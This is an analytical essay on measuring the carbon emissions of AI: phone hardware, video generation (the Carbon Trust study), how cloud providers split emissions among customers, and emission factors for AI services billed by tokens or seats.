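The objection is weaker for a feature that older phones can't run, because someone who wants the feature may replace a phone that still works. Almost any phone can open a chatbot's website, but a model with 4 billion parameters needs a fast NPU and plenty of free memory. Both phones in the *Tandem* tests had 16 GB of memory.

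Evidence suggests that manufacturing hardware suited to AI causes more emissions. Fu and colleagues calculate that giving one of their boards faster memory and an NPU eight times as powerful would raise its embodied emissions by 36%. In the Pixel, each gigabyte of working memory accounts for 0.6 kg of embodied emissions, so going from 8 to 16 GB would add 4.8 kg. If makers add the memory for AI, the extra emissions belong in an AI inventory even if nobody replaces a phone early.

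There is much less evidence that AI shortens the lives of phones. Arcep has seen no large effect so far, and none of the studies of on-device models measures it. But even a small effect would matter. If a phone's manufacture emitted 60 kg and its owner runs a hundred steps a day, the electricity emits about 57 g a year, including charging losses. If AI features led the owner to replace the phone after two and a half years instead of three, manufacturing emissions would rise from 20 kg to 24 kg a year, an increase of about 70 times the electricity emissions. Replacing the phone just three days early would add about as much as the electricity does.

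## AI video generation: a service with large outputs

A phone can run a small language model, but commercial video services run their models on racks of accelerators in data centres because a few seconds of video need far more computation than a text answer. Film and television producers already use these services and need figures for their carbon accounts. The Carbon Trust's *The carbon impact of AI video generation* (2026) proposes a method for calculating these figures and tries it on a real scene.

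DIMPACT, a coalition of media companies that works on the environmental impact of digital media, commissioned the study. The BBC, Netflix, Sky and Spotify paid for it, and ITV also gave feedback. The funders use video generation themselves, so they have an interest in the result, though the Carbon Trust says the views are its own. Seven outside experts commented on drafts. One of them, Sasha Luccioni, co-wrote the paper that supplies most of the study's energy figures. The Carbon Trust asked all the leading developers of video models for data and received no substantive replies.

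### The unit and the boundary

The study's proposed functional unit is one five-second clip at 720p (1,280 by 720 pixels) and 30 frames per second, generated in 50 denoising steps. Video models usually start from random noise and remove a little of it at each denoising step until a picture emerges. A second proposed unit, for producers, is a finished scene or advert of a stated length and quality.

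The study's main result is for a different clip, which lasts 5.4 seconds and has only 15 frames per second, or 81 frames in total. Generating it on the US grid emits 49 to 88 g of CO2e. The proposed unit has 150 frames. By the study's energy formula, generating it would take about three times as much energy and emit roughly 150 to 270 g.

The boundary is wide on paper, but the calculation for one clip does not cover all of it:

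| Source | Inside the proposed boundary | In the 49 to 88 g |
|---|---|---|
| GPUs generating the clip | Yes | Yes, from a formula |
| Other parts of the server | Yes | Yes, adds 18% |
| Cooling and power losses | Yes | Yes, a PUE of 1.1 |
| Idle machines | Yes | No |
| Training | Yes | Assumed to be 10% to 100% of generation |
| Hardware manufacture | Yes | Assumed to be 5% of the total |
| Data-centre building | Yes, unless shown to be minor | No separate figure |
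| Storage, outside networks, viewers' devices | No | No |
| Discarded attempts | Only for a finished scene | No |

According to the study, constructing the building emits 0.5% as much as running the computers at a typical site in Virginia, but 8% as much at a lightly loaded site in France, where electricity is much cleaner.

These assumptions are enough to reconstruct the range:

| Per clip | Low | Middle | High |
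|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity for generation | 42 g | 42 g | 42 g |
| Training | 4 g | 21 g | 42 g |
| Hardware manufacture | 2 g | 3 g | 4 g |
| Total | 49 g | 66 g | 88 g |

(Rounding accounts for the missing gram in the first column.) The whole spread comes from the training assumption, and no developer has disclosed what it took to train a commercial video model. The study divides training emissions by energy instead of by number of clips, because dividing by clips would make high-resolution video look better at the expense of low-resolution video. A clip that takes ten times the energy is therefore assigned ten times the training emissions.

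### Where the energy figure comes from

The electricity figure in the first row is based on one model, the smaller version of Wan 2.1, which has 1.3 billion parameters. Delavande, Pierrard and Luccioni (2025), in *Video Killed the Energy Budget*, ran it on a single Nvidia H100. One clip took 410 seconds and used 90.5 Wh, of which the GPU used 78.8 Wh, the processor 7.4 Wh and the memory an estimated 4.3 Wh. The Carbon Trust adds its own allowances for the rest of the server and for cooling to the GPU's share, which gives 102 Wh.

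The same paper supplies the formula that predicts energy for other settings. Wan compresses the video and cuts it into blocks:

blocks = (1 + frames ÷ 4) × (height ÷ 16) × (width ÷ 16)

The model represents an 81-frame video at 720p as 21.25 × 45 × 80 = 76,500 blocks. At every denoising step, it compares each block with every other block, so most of the computation grows with the square of the number of blocks, and the rest grows in proportion to that number. Energy predictions were within 12% of measurements on average when the researchers varied the resolution, 7% when they varied the number of frames and 2% when they varied the number of steps.

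The next table shows the effect of one change at a time, calculated with the formula and the study's middle assumptions. The two rows for other models use Delavande and colleagues' measurements at those models' default settings.

| Change | Energy | Emissions |
|---|---|---|
| None (5.4 seconds, 720p, 50 steps) | 102 Wh | 66 g |
| 25 steps | 51 Wh | 33 g |
| 10.8 seconds | 360 Wh | 230 g |
| 1080p | 470 Wh | 305 g |
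| Wan 2.1 with 14 billion parameters | 467 Wh | 300 g |
| CogVideoX-5B, smaller and fewer frames | 28 Wh | 18 g |
| French electricity | 102 Wh | 13 g |

Doubling a clip's length multiplies the energy by 3.5, so two five-second clips take much less energy than one ten-second clip. Going from 720p to 1080p produces 2.25 times as many pixels but takes 4.6 times the energy. Across the seven models that Delavande and colleagues tested, energy per clip ranged from 0.14 to 415 Wh, though the model that used the least made only 16 small frames in four steps.

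### Discarded attempts

Few producers use the first clip a model makes. Coca-Cola's one-minute holiday advert for 2025 took 70,000 generated clips, according to its creators. The Carbon Trust estimates that generating them emitted 2.6 tonnes of CO2e, at 90 Wh per clip. It also cites an outside estimate of 27 tonnes, which implies about 1 kWh per clip.

A discarded clip takes as much energy as one that reaches the screen. The formula for finished video therefore needs one more term:

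emissions per usable clip = attempts per usable clip × emissions per attempt + finishing work

Discarded attempts run on the same accelerators as the others, but they should have their own line in an inventory because the provider controls the energy used per attempt, while the director controls the number of attempts. Comparing models by emissions per generated clip can also be misleading, because a model that uses twice the energy per attempt but needs a third as many attempts emits a third less per usable clip.

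In the study's single case, a studio filmed a fast-moving scene for a streaming series against a plain background, then used AI to replace the background with a more complex one. The finished scene lasts 53 seconds and took 2,137 generated clips, 687 made with cloud services and 1,450 on the studio's own workstations. The studio generated all the clips at 720p and used another AI model to enlarge 87 of them to 4K.

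The study gives 900 to 2,100 kg for the scene on the US grid. Its activity data and middle emission factors give this breakdown:

| Source | Activity data | Emission factor | Emissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud clips | 687 clips of 8 seconds | 27 g per second | 148 kg |
| Workstation electricity | 794 kWh | 410 g per kWh | 326 kg |
| Training of the models run locally | 794 kWh | 26 g per kWh | 21 kg |
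| Making the workstations | 2,935 hours | 20 g per hour | 59 kg |
| Enlarging clips to 4K | 87 clips | 0.66 kg per clip | 58 kg |
| Artists' computers and still images | Remainder | | About 390 kg |
| Total | | | About 1,000 kg |

(The cloud factor looks too low. The study's 494 Wh for an eight-second clip implies 25 g per second for electricity alone on this grid, but its table has 17 g. Correcting this would add about 70 kg.)

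The first four rows, which cover making the clips, total 554 kg. The studio enlarged about three clips per shot, so the scene has roughly 29 shots. Each shot needed at least one cloud clip to clean up the filmed background and one local clip to restyle it, a minimum of about 58 clips. If all of them had worked the first time, they would have emitted about 14 kg. The other 540 kg, more than half of the scene's total, came from repeated attempts.

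The Carbon Trust's *New report explores path to better understand and manage AI video emissions*, which publicises the study, compares the emissions from one clip with those from a cup of pod coffee. The comparison is fair for someone who makes one clip for fun, but this scene took about 37 attempts for each clip it needed.

Producers and studios sometimes require a minimum number of revisions by contract, which accounts for some of these attempts. Others could be made at a lower resolution to save energy. By Delavande and colleagues' formula, a draft at 480p takes about 23% of the energy of one at 720p, so 36 drafts and one final clip would use a quarter of the energy of 37 full attempts. This works only if the final clip resembles the chosen draft, and regenerating a clip at a higher resolution does not guarantee that it will.

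### The comparison with conventional visual effects

The study compares generating the background with AI to building it as a 3D model and rendering it on workstations, not to conventional filming. The boundary starts after the shoot because the camera crew filmed the scene either way.

| | Clips or computing time | Emissions on the US grid |
|---|---|---|
| AI, as the studio did it | 2,137 clips | 900 to 2,100 kg |
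| AI, with three times the attempts | 6,411 clips | 2,000 to 5,500 kg |
| Conventional rendering | 66,000 to 201,000 hours | 8,500 to 25,000 kg |

AI's advantage looks large, but the evidence for the two methods differs. The studio metered the electricity for the clips it made on its workstations. Nobody made the conventional version, so the rendering hours come from the studio's records of similar projects. The paper warns against applying the result to other productions. For example, a British studio that generated its clips at 1080p in American data centres would not emit significantly more or less than if it rendered on its own workstations, because the British grid is cleaner.

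Repeated attempts could also close the gap. Making a clip in this scene emitted about 0.26 kg on average. At that rate, AI would match the low estimate for rendering after about 31,000 clips, even if the artists worked no extra hours. Making Coca-Cola's 70,000 clips would emit 18 tonnes, well within the range for conventional rendering.

The comparison also depends on what the studio would otherwise have done. It would have used full rendering, which makes this case fairly favourable to AI generation. A production that couldn't afford rendering might have kept the plain background, and then the whole 900 to 2,100 kg would be additional emissions.

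Replacing filming altogether might save more. *Measured from the feed* (Coignion, Bugeau and colleagues, 2026), a study of the whole video-generation industry, cites emissions of 2,840 tonnes for an average large-budget film, including travel, sets and generators. It also notes that producers often add generated clips to footage they have shot anyway, in which case the clips' emissions are added to those from filming.

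### Storing and delivering the video

The Carbon Trust leaves out storage, outside networks and viewers' devices. It argues that a streaming company makes a programme once and delivers it many times, whereas each AI prompt uses so much energy that storing and sending the clip matters less. It gives no numbers for this, but the argument holds for clips that few people watch. Coignion and colleagues calculated that storing replicated copies of clips for several years accounts for under 0.2% of the industry's emissions, because the average clip is about 2.5 megabytes.

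The energy used to deliver a clip depends on how often it is viewed and over which network. With the disputed average factors from the Stable Diffusion case, sending 2.5 megabytes takes about 0.04 Wh over a fixed line and 0.25 Wh over a mobile network. At that size, delivering a clip that took 102 Wh to generate would use as much energy as generating it after about 2,400 fixed-line views or 400 mobile views, and clips on social media can easily exceed both numbers.

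If a million households watched the finished 53-second scene on 100-watt televisions, the sets would use about 1,470 kWh, which would cause 600 kg of carbon emissions on the US grid. These emissions don't affect the comparison between AI and rendering, since the televisions use the same power in both cases, but a footprint of the programme should include them.

### Other measurements of video models

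Published energy figures for one clip range from 0.14 Wh to nearly 1 kWh. They cover different equipment, so the table of the main figures lists what each one includes.

| Source | Clip | What it counts | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chung and colleagues, lowest | Default settings | GPU | 7 Wh |
| Coignion and colleagues | Industry average, about 6.5 seconds | GPU while generating | 24 Wh |
| Delavande and colleagues, Wan 1.3B | 5.4 seconds, 720p | GPU | 79 Wh |
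| Coignion and colleagues | Industry average, about 6.5 seconds | All electricity, including idle time and training | 100 Wh |
| Carbon Trust, Wan 1.3B | 5.4 seconds, 720p | Server and cooling | 102 Wh |
| Seedance 1.5, a commercial model | 8 seconds, 720p | GPU | 102 Wh |
| Chung and colleagues, HunyuanVideo | 129 frames, 720p | GPU | 322 Wh |
| Kim and colleagues, CogVideoX | 5 seconds | GPU | 944 Wh |

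The two figures of about 100 Wh for a short clip match by coincidence. Coignion and colleagues start from 24 Wh of GPU energy and multiply it by four to cover servers, cooling, idle machines, storage and the industry's training runs. Without training and storage, the multiplier is about 2.7. The Carbon Trust multiplies by 1.3, mainly because it adds nothing for idle machines. With a multiplier of 2.7, its clip would take about 215 Wh instead of 102.

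The two studies' estimates are closer for training. Coignion and colleagues put training emissions at 46% of those from generation, near the Carbon Trust's middle assumption of 50%. But the agreement is weak evidence, because Coignion and colleagues scaled up a few published training runs of small open models and assumed 20 to 40 runs a year across the industry.

The GPU-only rows differ mostly because of the clips' settings. In *Where Do the Joules Go?*, Chung, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured video models on current data-centre GPUs. They recorded about 80 Wh for the larger Wan model at 480p, while Delavande and colleagues recorded 360 Wh at 720p. The difference in resolution explains most of the gap. The figures for CogVideoX differ even more. Kim and colleagues cite 3.4 MJ (944 Wh) for a five-second clip, whereas Delavande and colleagues measured 22 Wh for an early version with 49 small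 frames. Chung and colleagues found that a later version makes much larger frames, so the two figures probably describe different versions.

The hardware matters much less. Nvidia's newer B200 used a median of only 4% less energy per video than the H100 when both had to meet the same time limit. Batching, which saves a lot of energy for chatbots, changed the energy per clip by at most 3.3% in measurements that Coignion and colleagues cite.

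Software makes a much larger difference. To generate an eight-second clip at 720p, Seedance used 102 Wh of GPU energy, while the Carbon Trust's formula predicts 381 Wh. The formula describes a research version of Wan without the shortcuts that commercial services use, such as reusing intermediate results and calculating with less precise numbers.

For commercial services, the Carbon Trust's two largest errors therefore have opposite effects on its estimate. Multiplying Seedance's 102 Wh by 2.7 gives about 280 Wh for the eight-second clip, compared with the Carbon Trust's 494 Wh. The Carbon Trust's cloud figure is probably too high even though it leaves out idle machines, but this conclusion rests on one commercial model and on assumptions about how busy the industry's machines are.

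## Cloud providers' carbon reports: dividing up shared infrastructure

The studio in the Carbon Trust's study metered the electricity for clips it made on its own workstations, but nobody metered the 687 clips it made with cloud services. Many AI services run entirely on rented machines, and their operators depend on the cloud provider for an emissions figure. The provider can measure the electricity of a whole data centre quite accurately. Dividing that electricity among customers is harder, because they share machines, some machines are kept idle in reserve, and one cooling plant serves all the machines. The customers' shares should also add up to the provider's total, or some emissions will be left out and others counted twice.

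### Two customers and ten machines

Suppose a provider runs ten identical machines for an hour. Each draws 1 kW when busy and 0.3 kW when idle, on the 400 g/kWh grid used in earlier examples. Customer A reserves six machines but keeps only two busy. Customer B reserves two and keeps both busy. The provider holds the last two as spares.

Excluding cooling, the ten machines use 5.8 kWh and emit 2.32 kg. Each customer's busy machines account for 0.80 kg. The idle machines account for the other 0.72 kg, with 0.48 kg from the four that A reserved but didn't use and 0.24 kg from the spares.

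The provider could divide the 2.32 kg by reserved machine-hours, by busy machine-hours or by spending. For spending, assume that A's machines cost $2 an hour and B's cost $4 because they come with extra software, and that A has negotiated a 50% discount. The last two columns show the emissions assigned to each customer on top of its own 0.80 kg.

| Rule | A's total | B's total | A pays for idle machines | B pays for idle machines |
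|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reserved machine-hours | 1.74 kg | 0.58 kg | 0.94 kg | −0.22 kg |
| Busy machine-hours | 1.16 kg | 1.16 kg | 0.36 kg | 0.36 kg |
| Spending at list price | 1.39 kg | 0.93 kg | 0.59 kg | 0.13 kg |
| Spending after the discount | 0.99 kg | 1.33 kg | 0.19 kg | 0.53 kg |

Every row adds up to 2.32 kg, so the total doesn't show which rule is right. Dividing by reservations counts A's waste in A's figure, but it treats busy and idle machines alike, so B's figure is lower than the emissions of B's own two machines. Dividing by use assigns B half of the idle machines' emissions, although B wasted nothing. Under the spending rules, the result depends on software prices and A's skill at bargaining, neither of which changes how much electricity the machines use.

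Dividing a fixed total also means that A's choices can raise B's share even if B changes nothing. If A gives up three of its unused machines and the provider keeps them switched on as spares, total emissions stay the same. Under the reservation rule, though, A's share falls to 1.39 kg and B's rises 60%, from 0.58 to 0.93 kg.

### Google's method

Google combines all three rules. *Carbon accounting in the Cloud* (Schneider and Mattia, 2024) describes how the company divides its electricity use first among internal teams and then among cloud customers.

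The method first splits each machine's power in each hour into idle and dynamic power, which Ligozat and colleagues call static and dynamic consumption. An idle server draws about 45% of its peak power, and doubling a machine's load from 40% to 80% raises its power by only about 30%.

Google assigns dynamic power to the teams using the machine's processor in that hour, in proportion to their use. It assigns idle power to whoever reserved the capacity, reasoning that it installs machines to meet reservations. Some machines, including nearly all of Google's AI machines, each belong to a single team, which is assigned all their idle power. To add up reservations of different resources on shared machines, Google weights them by power. One processor core counts as much as 20 gigabytes of memory, one terabyte of flash storage or six terabytes of hard disk.

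In the paper's example, two users share a cluster with 6 MW of idle power. One has reserved the whole cluster for high-priority jobs, and the other runs low-priority jobs in whatever capacity is left unused.

| | Day | Night |
|---|---|---|
| Measured power | 14 MW | 12 MW |
| Idle power, all to the high-priority user | 6 MW | 6 MW |
| Dynamic power | 8 MW | 6 MW |
| High-priority user's share of the work | 75% | 50% |
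| High-priority user's total | 12 MW | 9 MW |
| Low-priority user's total | 2 MW | 3 MW |

At night the two users do equal amounts of work, but the high-priority user is assigned three times as much of the power. That is reasonable if the cluster exists for that user, and it rewards the other for using capacity that would otherwise sit idle.

Under this rule, customers A and B would be assigned 1.46 and 0.86 kg. Each is assigned the emissions from its own machines, busy or idle, plus a share of those from the two spares in proportion to its reservations. I would not expect either customer to object much, but I would expect stronger objections to the splits in the earlier table.

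Google's teams also use services run by other teams. Gmail, for example, keeps its files on an internal storage system called Colossus. For the largest shared services, which account for about two thirds of the energy of all shared services, Google knows what resources each team uses and assigns the energy to teams accordingly. For the rest, it relies on internal charges. If the advertising team pays $1,000 of the $10,000 that a storage service charges in a day, Google assigns it 10% of that service's footprint. Shared services also use one another, so Google repeats this step once; it found that further rounds change little. It then multiplies each team's energy by the hourly PUE and, for location-based emissions, the hourly carbon intensity of the local grid.

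In the last step, Google divides each team's footprint among the items customers buy, in proportion to their list prices. Suppose a team uses 30 Wh and sells 10 units of an item that costs $28 and 15 units of one that costs $16. Total sales at list price are $520, which works out to 0.058 Wh per dollar, or 1.62 Wh for each unit of the more expensive item and 0.92 Wh for each unit of the cheaper one. (The paper's table swaps the two quantities, but its results follow from the ones given here.) Schneider and Mattia acknowledge that if two items use the same electricity and one costs 20% less, its reported footprint is 20% lower. A customer who switches to it reduces the reported footprint but not the electricity used.

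Even then, the customers' shares may not add up to the total, for example because some machines belong to a general pool that no product uses directly. Google corrects this by multiplying every share by the same factor. If the shares added up to 95 of 100 tonnes, each would rise by about 5%.

Google Cloud's *Carbon Footprint reporting methodology* divides emissions from hardware, buildings and fuel among customers in proportion to electricity use, so a customer who uses 1% of Google Cloud's electricity is assigned 1% of its worldwide emissions from these sources. A customer on old machines is therefore assigned the same hardware emissions per kilowatt-hour as one on new machines.

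### The Amazon, Microsoft and Google tools in 2026

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud each give customers a free monthly carbon report. *Reconciling Bottom-Up Metrics with Top-Down Reporting for Cloud Carbon Accounting* (Wiesner, Lannelongue and colleagues, 2026) compares the three as part of a survey of 50 providers, and the table uses that comparison.

| | AWS | Azure | Google Cloud |
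|---|---|---|---|
| Scope 1 (fuel, refrigerants) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Scope 2, location-based | Yes | No | Yes |
| Scope 2, market-based | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Scope 3: making the hardware | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Scope 3: making the buildings | Yes | No | Yes |
| Scope 3: producing fuels, grid losses | Yes | No | Yes |
| Scope 3: disposing of hardware | No | Yes | No |
| Scope 3: staff travel | No | No | Yes |
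| Finest detail | Account, service category, region | Individual resource | Project, service, region |
| Main rule for customers' shares | Use, or standardised revenue | Cost before discounts | Use weighted by list price |

Azure's missing location-based figure matters most. At Google Cloud, market-based emissions were on average 63% lower than location-based ones in 2023, so Azure's market-based figure can't be compared with a location-based one from Google or AWS.

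Amazon works from the building downwards. Amazon's *AWS Customer Carbon Footprint Methodology* (2025) follows 500 tonnes through the steps:

1. One group of server racks accounts for 600 of a site's 1,000 kVA of planned power, so it takes 60% of the 500 tonnes, or 300. (The document prints 80% here, but continues with 300.)
2. Amazon adds 100 tonnes for making the racks, which gives 400.
3. A cloud service that uses a quarter of the racks' capacity takes 100 tonnes.
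4. A customer with half of that service's usage takes 50.

Amazon first divides emissions according to the power it plans for each kind of rack, so a rack that draws less than expected is still assigned its full share. For services without their own racks, Amazon uses a different last step, dividing emissions in proportion to revenue with discounts removed. AWS has also spread the emissions of unused capacity over all its customers since version 2.0 of the method.

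Providers also assume different equipment lifetimes. Amazon spreads a rack's manufacturing emissions over six years, and Google over four. For the server in the Moshi study, with manufacturing emissions of 5,430 kg, that is 75 kg a month at Amazon and 113 kg at Google. For buildings, Amazon uses 50 years and Google 20. After six years, Amazon counts a rack's manufacturing emissions as zero, which avoids double counting but makes old racks look better than they are to a customer choosing where to run a job.

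Azure has the most detailed breakdown. Microsoft's *What is Azure carbon optimization (Preview)* describes monthly figures, going back twelve months, for each resource, such as one virtual machine (a share of a server that behaves like a separate computer). But Wiesner and colleagues found that Azure weights customers' shares by cost, so much of this detail reflects how each customer's bill is divided among resources. Microsoft will retire its older tool, the Emissions Impact Dashboard, on 31 March 2027, so customers still using it will have to move.

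All three reports give little detail about AI. Llopis-Garcia notes that AWS names only its main computing, storage and content-delivery services and puts everything else under "Other", while Google lists its AI platform, Vertex AI, and its Gemini service separately. None of the three breaks down emissions by AI model, so a company that uses a small model for most requests and a large one for a few can't tell from these reports which model emits more.

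Google's AI figures were also incomplete until this year. According to Google Cloud's *Carbon Footprint* (2026), the change log for its emissions reporting tool, Google has assigned customers AI inference emissions since its January 2026 data that it previously assigned to no cloud service. It made the change to match the method behind its figure for the median Gemini prompt. Reported emissions rose, mainly for Vertex AI. Google spread the increase over everything sold under each affected service, so a customer who uses Vertex AI for something other than inference is also assigned part of it.

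Google checks that customers' electricity emissions add up to the total for Google Cloud, but this check evidently did not reveal the missing inference emissions, presumably because the total also omitted them.

A jump between December 2025 and January 2026 may therefore reflect the new method rather than more use. Past figures can change at the other companies too. AWS recalculated and republished its 2025 data in April 2026, according to its *Customer Carbon Footprint Tool release notes for 2026* (2026).

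Smaller providers often don't offer emissions figures for individual customers. Only 15 of the 50 companies in the survey do, and none of the ten that specialise in renting GPUs, including CoreWeave and Lambda, does.

Wiesner and colleagues also checked the documented methods of the eleven providers that report on general-purpose computing to see whether a customer's efforts to cut emissions would lower its reported figure. None documents a reduction for running the same job at an hour when electricity is cleaner, even though Google calculates its own emissions hourly. Only Scaleway, a French provider, clearly lowers the figure when a customer's processors are less busy, and its estimates for GPUs don't account for how busy they are.

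### Workload estimates against the provider's total

A company can also estimate emissions from the other end, by applying the basic formula to the energy its own programs use. The result rarely matches the provider's report. Wiesner and colleagues call the difference the residual and propose dividing it among the company's workloads, so that the estimates always add up to the reported total:

residual = provider's reported total − sum of the workload estimates

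workload's emissions = its own estimate + its share of the residual

The test case is a modelled language-model service that runs for three days on a server with eight H100 GPUs and generates 415 million tokens. Its demand pattern comes from real records of requests to Azure, and the carbon intensity of its electricity from California's grid. Its estimated emissions are about 58 kg, counting only the energy that the work adds above the server's idle power. Adding a share of the emissions from making the hardware, calculated by the Green Software Foundation's method, raises the estimate to 63 kg. The provider's reported figure is assumed to be 100 kg, with 80 kg for electricity and 20 kg for Scope 3.

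That leaves a residual of about 42 kg. Some of it should rise with the energy a workload uses, such as the losses in producing and delivering electricity. The rest depends on how much capacity the provider has to keep, such as idle power and the manufacture of servers. Wiesner and colleagues assign a tenth of the unexplained electricity emissions and half of Scope 3 to the first group:

| | Unexplained electricity | Scope 3 | Total |
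|---|---|---|---|
| Rises with energy use | 2.2 kg | 10.0 kg | 12.2 kg |
| Depends on capacity | 19.9 kg | 10.0 kg | 29.9 kg |
| Residual | 22.1 kg | 20.0 kg | 42.1 kg |

They divide the first group in proportion to each hour's estimated emissions. For the second, they give more weight to busy hours, because peak demand determines how many machines the provider needs. The capacity share ranges from 16 g per million tokens in quiet hours to 139 g in busy ones, compared with 72 g if every token were assigned the same amount. A team that moves a flexible job to a quiet hour gets a lower figure, and if enough teams do so, the provider may eventually need fewer machines.

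The 42 kg gap follows from the assumed report, so it is little guide to the size of real gaps. The assumed 22 kg also looks low for this server, which draws 2.5 kW when idle, or 216 kWh over three days including cooling. That electricity would emit only 22 kg on a grid that emits about 100 g per kWh, which is unusually clean for California.

On a real AWS account, the gap was reversed. The researchers' estimate for virtual machines was about twice Amazon's location-based figure for electricity emissions when the machines were idle and about five times at moderate load. Amazon's method doesn't account for how busy a rented machine is, which probably explains why the ratio grew with load, but this doesn't explain the twofold gap at idle. The estimate may be too high, or Amazon may draw its boundary or divide its emissions differently, and an outsider can't tell which.

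A negative residual also distorts incentives. If a company's estimates total 200 kg and the provider reports 100 kg, the 100 kg difference becomes a credit to divide among workloads. Dividing it by contribution to peak demand gives the largest credit to the workload that needs the most machines.

Carbon reports can also lack detail. The "Other" category held 67% to 96% of reported emissions in six months of data from an AWS account that ran a web service in Frankfurt. Amazon billed the same services separately, so it has more detailed usage data than it uses in the carbon report. Scaleway's daily totals changed when the researchers checked them again a week later, and the totals included emissions from before the researchers had opened the account.

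The Green Software Foundation argues that companies should keep the figures engineers use separate from those in annual reports. Wiesner and colleagues reply that nobody will trust an engineering figure whose improvements never reach the official one. Their complaint is fair, but forcing the figures to agree doesn't make either more accurate, since the totals will match however the residual is divided. For now, the size and sign of the residual are probably more useful than the reconciled figures, because a company with a large residual should question its provider's method or its own.

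### Productive and non-productive emissions

Dividing the emissions from idle capacity among customers makes the totals add up but hides how much capacity was idle. NADIKI, a German project on measuring the sustainability of AI systems, keeps it visible. ided.digital's *Calculate the environmental impact of software and AI* describes the method, in which every building, rack, server and application has an account of its environmental impact, with a balance that can never go down.

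Each account starts the year with one year's share of the emissions from making the item. Emissions from running it are then added. The account for a rack or server also includes a share of the building's emissions, listed separately as an indirect impact. Every account separates productive emissions, which support useful work, from non-productive emissions, which come from unused capacity.

ided.digital's example is a building with room for ten racks. Making the building caused 15,000 units of emissions, and making one rack caused 1,500. Both last 15 years, so the annual shares are 1,000 and 100 units. The rack can supply 5 kW but its servers draw only 2.5 kW, the PUE is 1.6 and the grid emits 1 kg per kWh. Treating a unit as 1 kg, the half-used rack's account at the end of the year is:

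| | Productive | Non-productive |
|---|---|---|
| Making the rack | 50 kg | 50 kg |
| Electricity for its servers (2.5 kW × 8,760 hours) | 21,900 kg | 0 |
| A tenth of the year's share of the building | 50 kg | 50 kg |
| Cooling and other overhead (2.5 kW × 0.6 × 8,760 hours) | 6,570 kg | 6,570 kg |
| Total | 28,570 kg | 6,670 kg |

The unused half of the rack draws no electricity, so its non-productive emissions come from manufacture, construction and cooling. The cooling row is doubtful because its 13,140 kg is the overhead for the half of the rack in use, and by that logic all of it is productive. In the project's server example, however, overhead depends on the server's full rated power, whether or not anyone uses it. Applying that rule to the rack would put 13,140 kg in each column and almost double the non-productive total.

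The electricity row has a larger problem, because the method judges a rack or server by how close its power comes to the maximum. By Schneider and Mattia's figures, an idle server draws about 45% of peak power. A rack drawing half its design power could therefore be doing almost nothing, and the method would still count 21,900 kg as productive. ided.digital accepts that power is a poor measure of a server's useful work and is developing another measure.

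The accounts work better for applications, because there they are based on the use of processors, memory, storage and networks. An application that reserves a virtual machine and uses 30% of it puts 30% of the machine's emissions in its productive account and 70% in its non-productive one. In the example with ten machines, customer A would have 0.80 kg of productive emissions and 0.48 kg of non-productive ones, and B would have 0.80 kg, all productive. The 0.24 kg from the spare machines would go in the provider's account. Each party can then see the waste it could have avoided, but the published accounts cover all the emissions only if the provider publishes its own.

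ided.digital divides a server's emissions among its parts, assigning 65% of the electricity emissions to processors and 80% of the manufacturing emissions to storage. These shares are based on a Dell server with 31 terabytes of flash storage and no GPUs, so an AI server would need its own shares.

Providers often overbook servers, letting customers together reserve up to twice a server's capacity, because customers rarely use everything they reserve at once. NADIKI divides each reservation by the server's physical capacity, so if reservations total 150% of capacity, the emissions assigned to applications would add up to one and a half times the server's emissions. Google avoids this by dividing each reservation by the total of all reservations, and NADIKI could do the same.

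## AI bought as a service, in a company's greenhouse gas accounts

Customers of the large cloud companies receive a monthly carbon report, but a company that pays for a chatbot by the seat, or for a language model by the token, usually receives only a bill and perhaps a count of messages or tokens. To enter the purchase in its greenhouse gas accounts, it needs an emission factor for something on that bill. Several groups published such factors in 2026, and two of them differ almost ninefold for the same million tokens.

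### Category 1 and its boundary

Under the GHG Protocol, a chatbot subscription belongs in Scope 3 Category 1, purchased goods and services. The minimum boundary for this category is cradle-to-gate, which covers emissions up to the point where the customer receives the service. Llopis-Garcia, who has published a token-based method for Category 1, concludes that counting only the provider's electricity falls short of that minimum. The customer's Category 1 emissions should also include a share of the emissions from making the provider's servers and buildings, even though the customer doesn't own them.

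He leaves out the provider's data storage, outside networks and the disposal of old hardware because together they come to about 0.7% of the emissions from serving requests. He also leaves the customer's own laptops and phones out of the AI line to avoid counting them twice, since the company already counts their electricity in Scope 2 and their manufacture among its equipment purchases.

### Tokens, seats or a bill

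Llopis-Garcia sorts AI services into tiers by what the customer can find out. A company chooses a tier for each service, so it may use several tiers at once.

| Tier | What the company has | Calculation | Typical service |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | The provider's carbon figure for this customer | Use the figure as it stands | None yet |
| 2a | Token counts for each model | Tokens × emission factor | A model that the company's own software calls |
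| 2b | Messages or seats | Convert to tokens, then multiply | ChatGPT Enterprise |
| 1 | The amount spent | Spending × a factor for the computer-services sector | Office software with AI built in |

Tier 3 is empty because no major provider gives customers independently checked carbon figures for their own use of a model.

Tier 2b depends on assumptions about how people use a chatbot. Llopis-Garcia assumes 928 input tokens and 282 output tokens per message, and 30 messages a month for each active seat. The software resends the whole conversation with every turn, so the billed input is much longer than what users type, 6.4 times as long in one collection of chats. The figure of 30 messages comes from British government trials of Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, and he considers it a low estimate for a chatbot.

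Hidden reasoning adds output tokens. He assumes that about 5% of conversations use a reasoning mode and that these produce 25 times as much output. The 5% comes from Anthropic's data for early 2025, when fewer chatbots reasoned by default, so it is probably too low now. The factor of 25 is his own guess. Tier 2a needs neither assumption, because the bill already includes the hidden tokens.

### Weighting the tokens

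Reading a token takes less energy than writing one, because the model processes a whole prompt together but writes the answer one token at a time. Reading a cached token takes less still. When software sends the same opening text again, the provider can reuse its earlier processing of that text. Llopis-Garcia therefore converts billed tokens into "effective" ones:

effective tokens = (output + 0.30 × new input + 0.05 × cached input) ÷ 1.339

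The 1.339 prevents double counting. His energy figures come from a public benchmark, the ML.ENERGY Leaderboard, which divides all the energy of a request by its output tokens. That figure already includes some energy for reading input, and the division takes it out again. His two standard requests show how much the weights matter:

| | New input | Cached input | Output | Billed tokens | Effective tokens |
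|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat message | 928 | 0 | 282 | 1,210 | 419 |
| One request by a coding agent | 7,614 | 76,986 | 400 | 85,000 | 4,879 |

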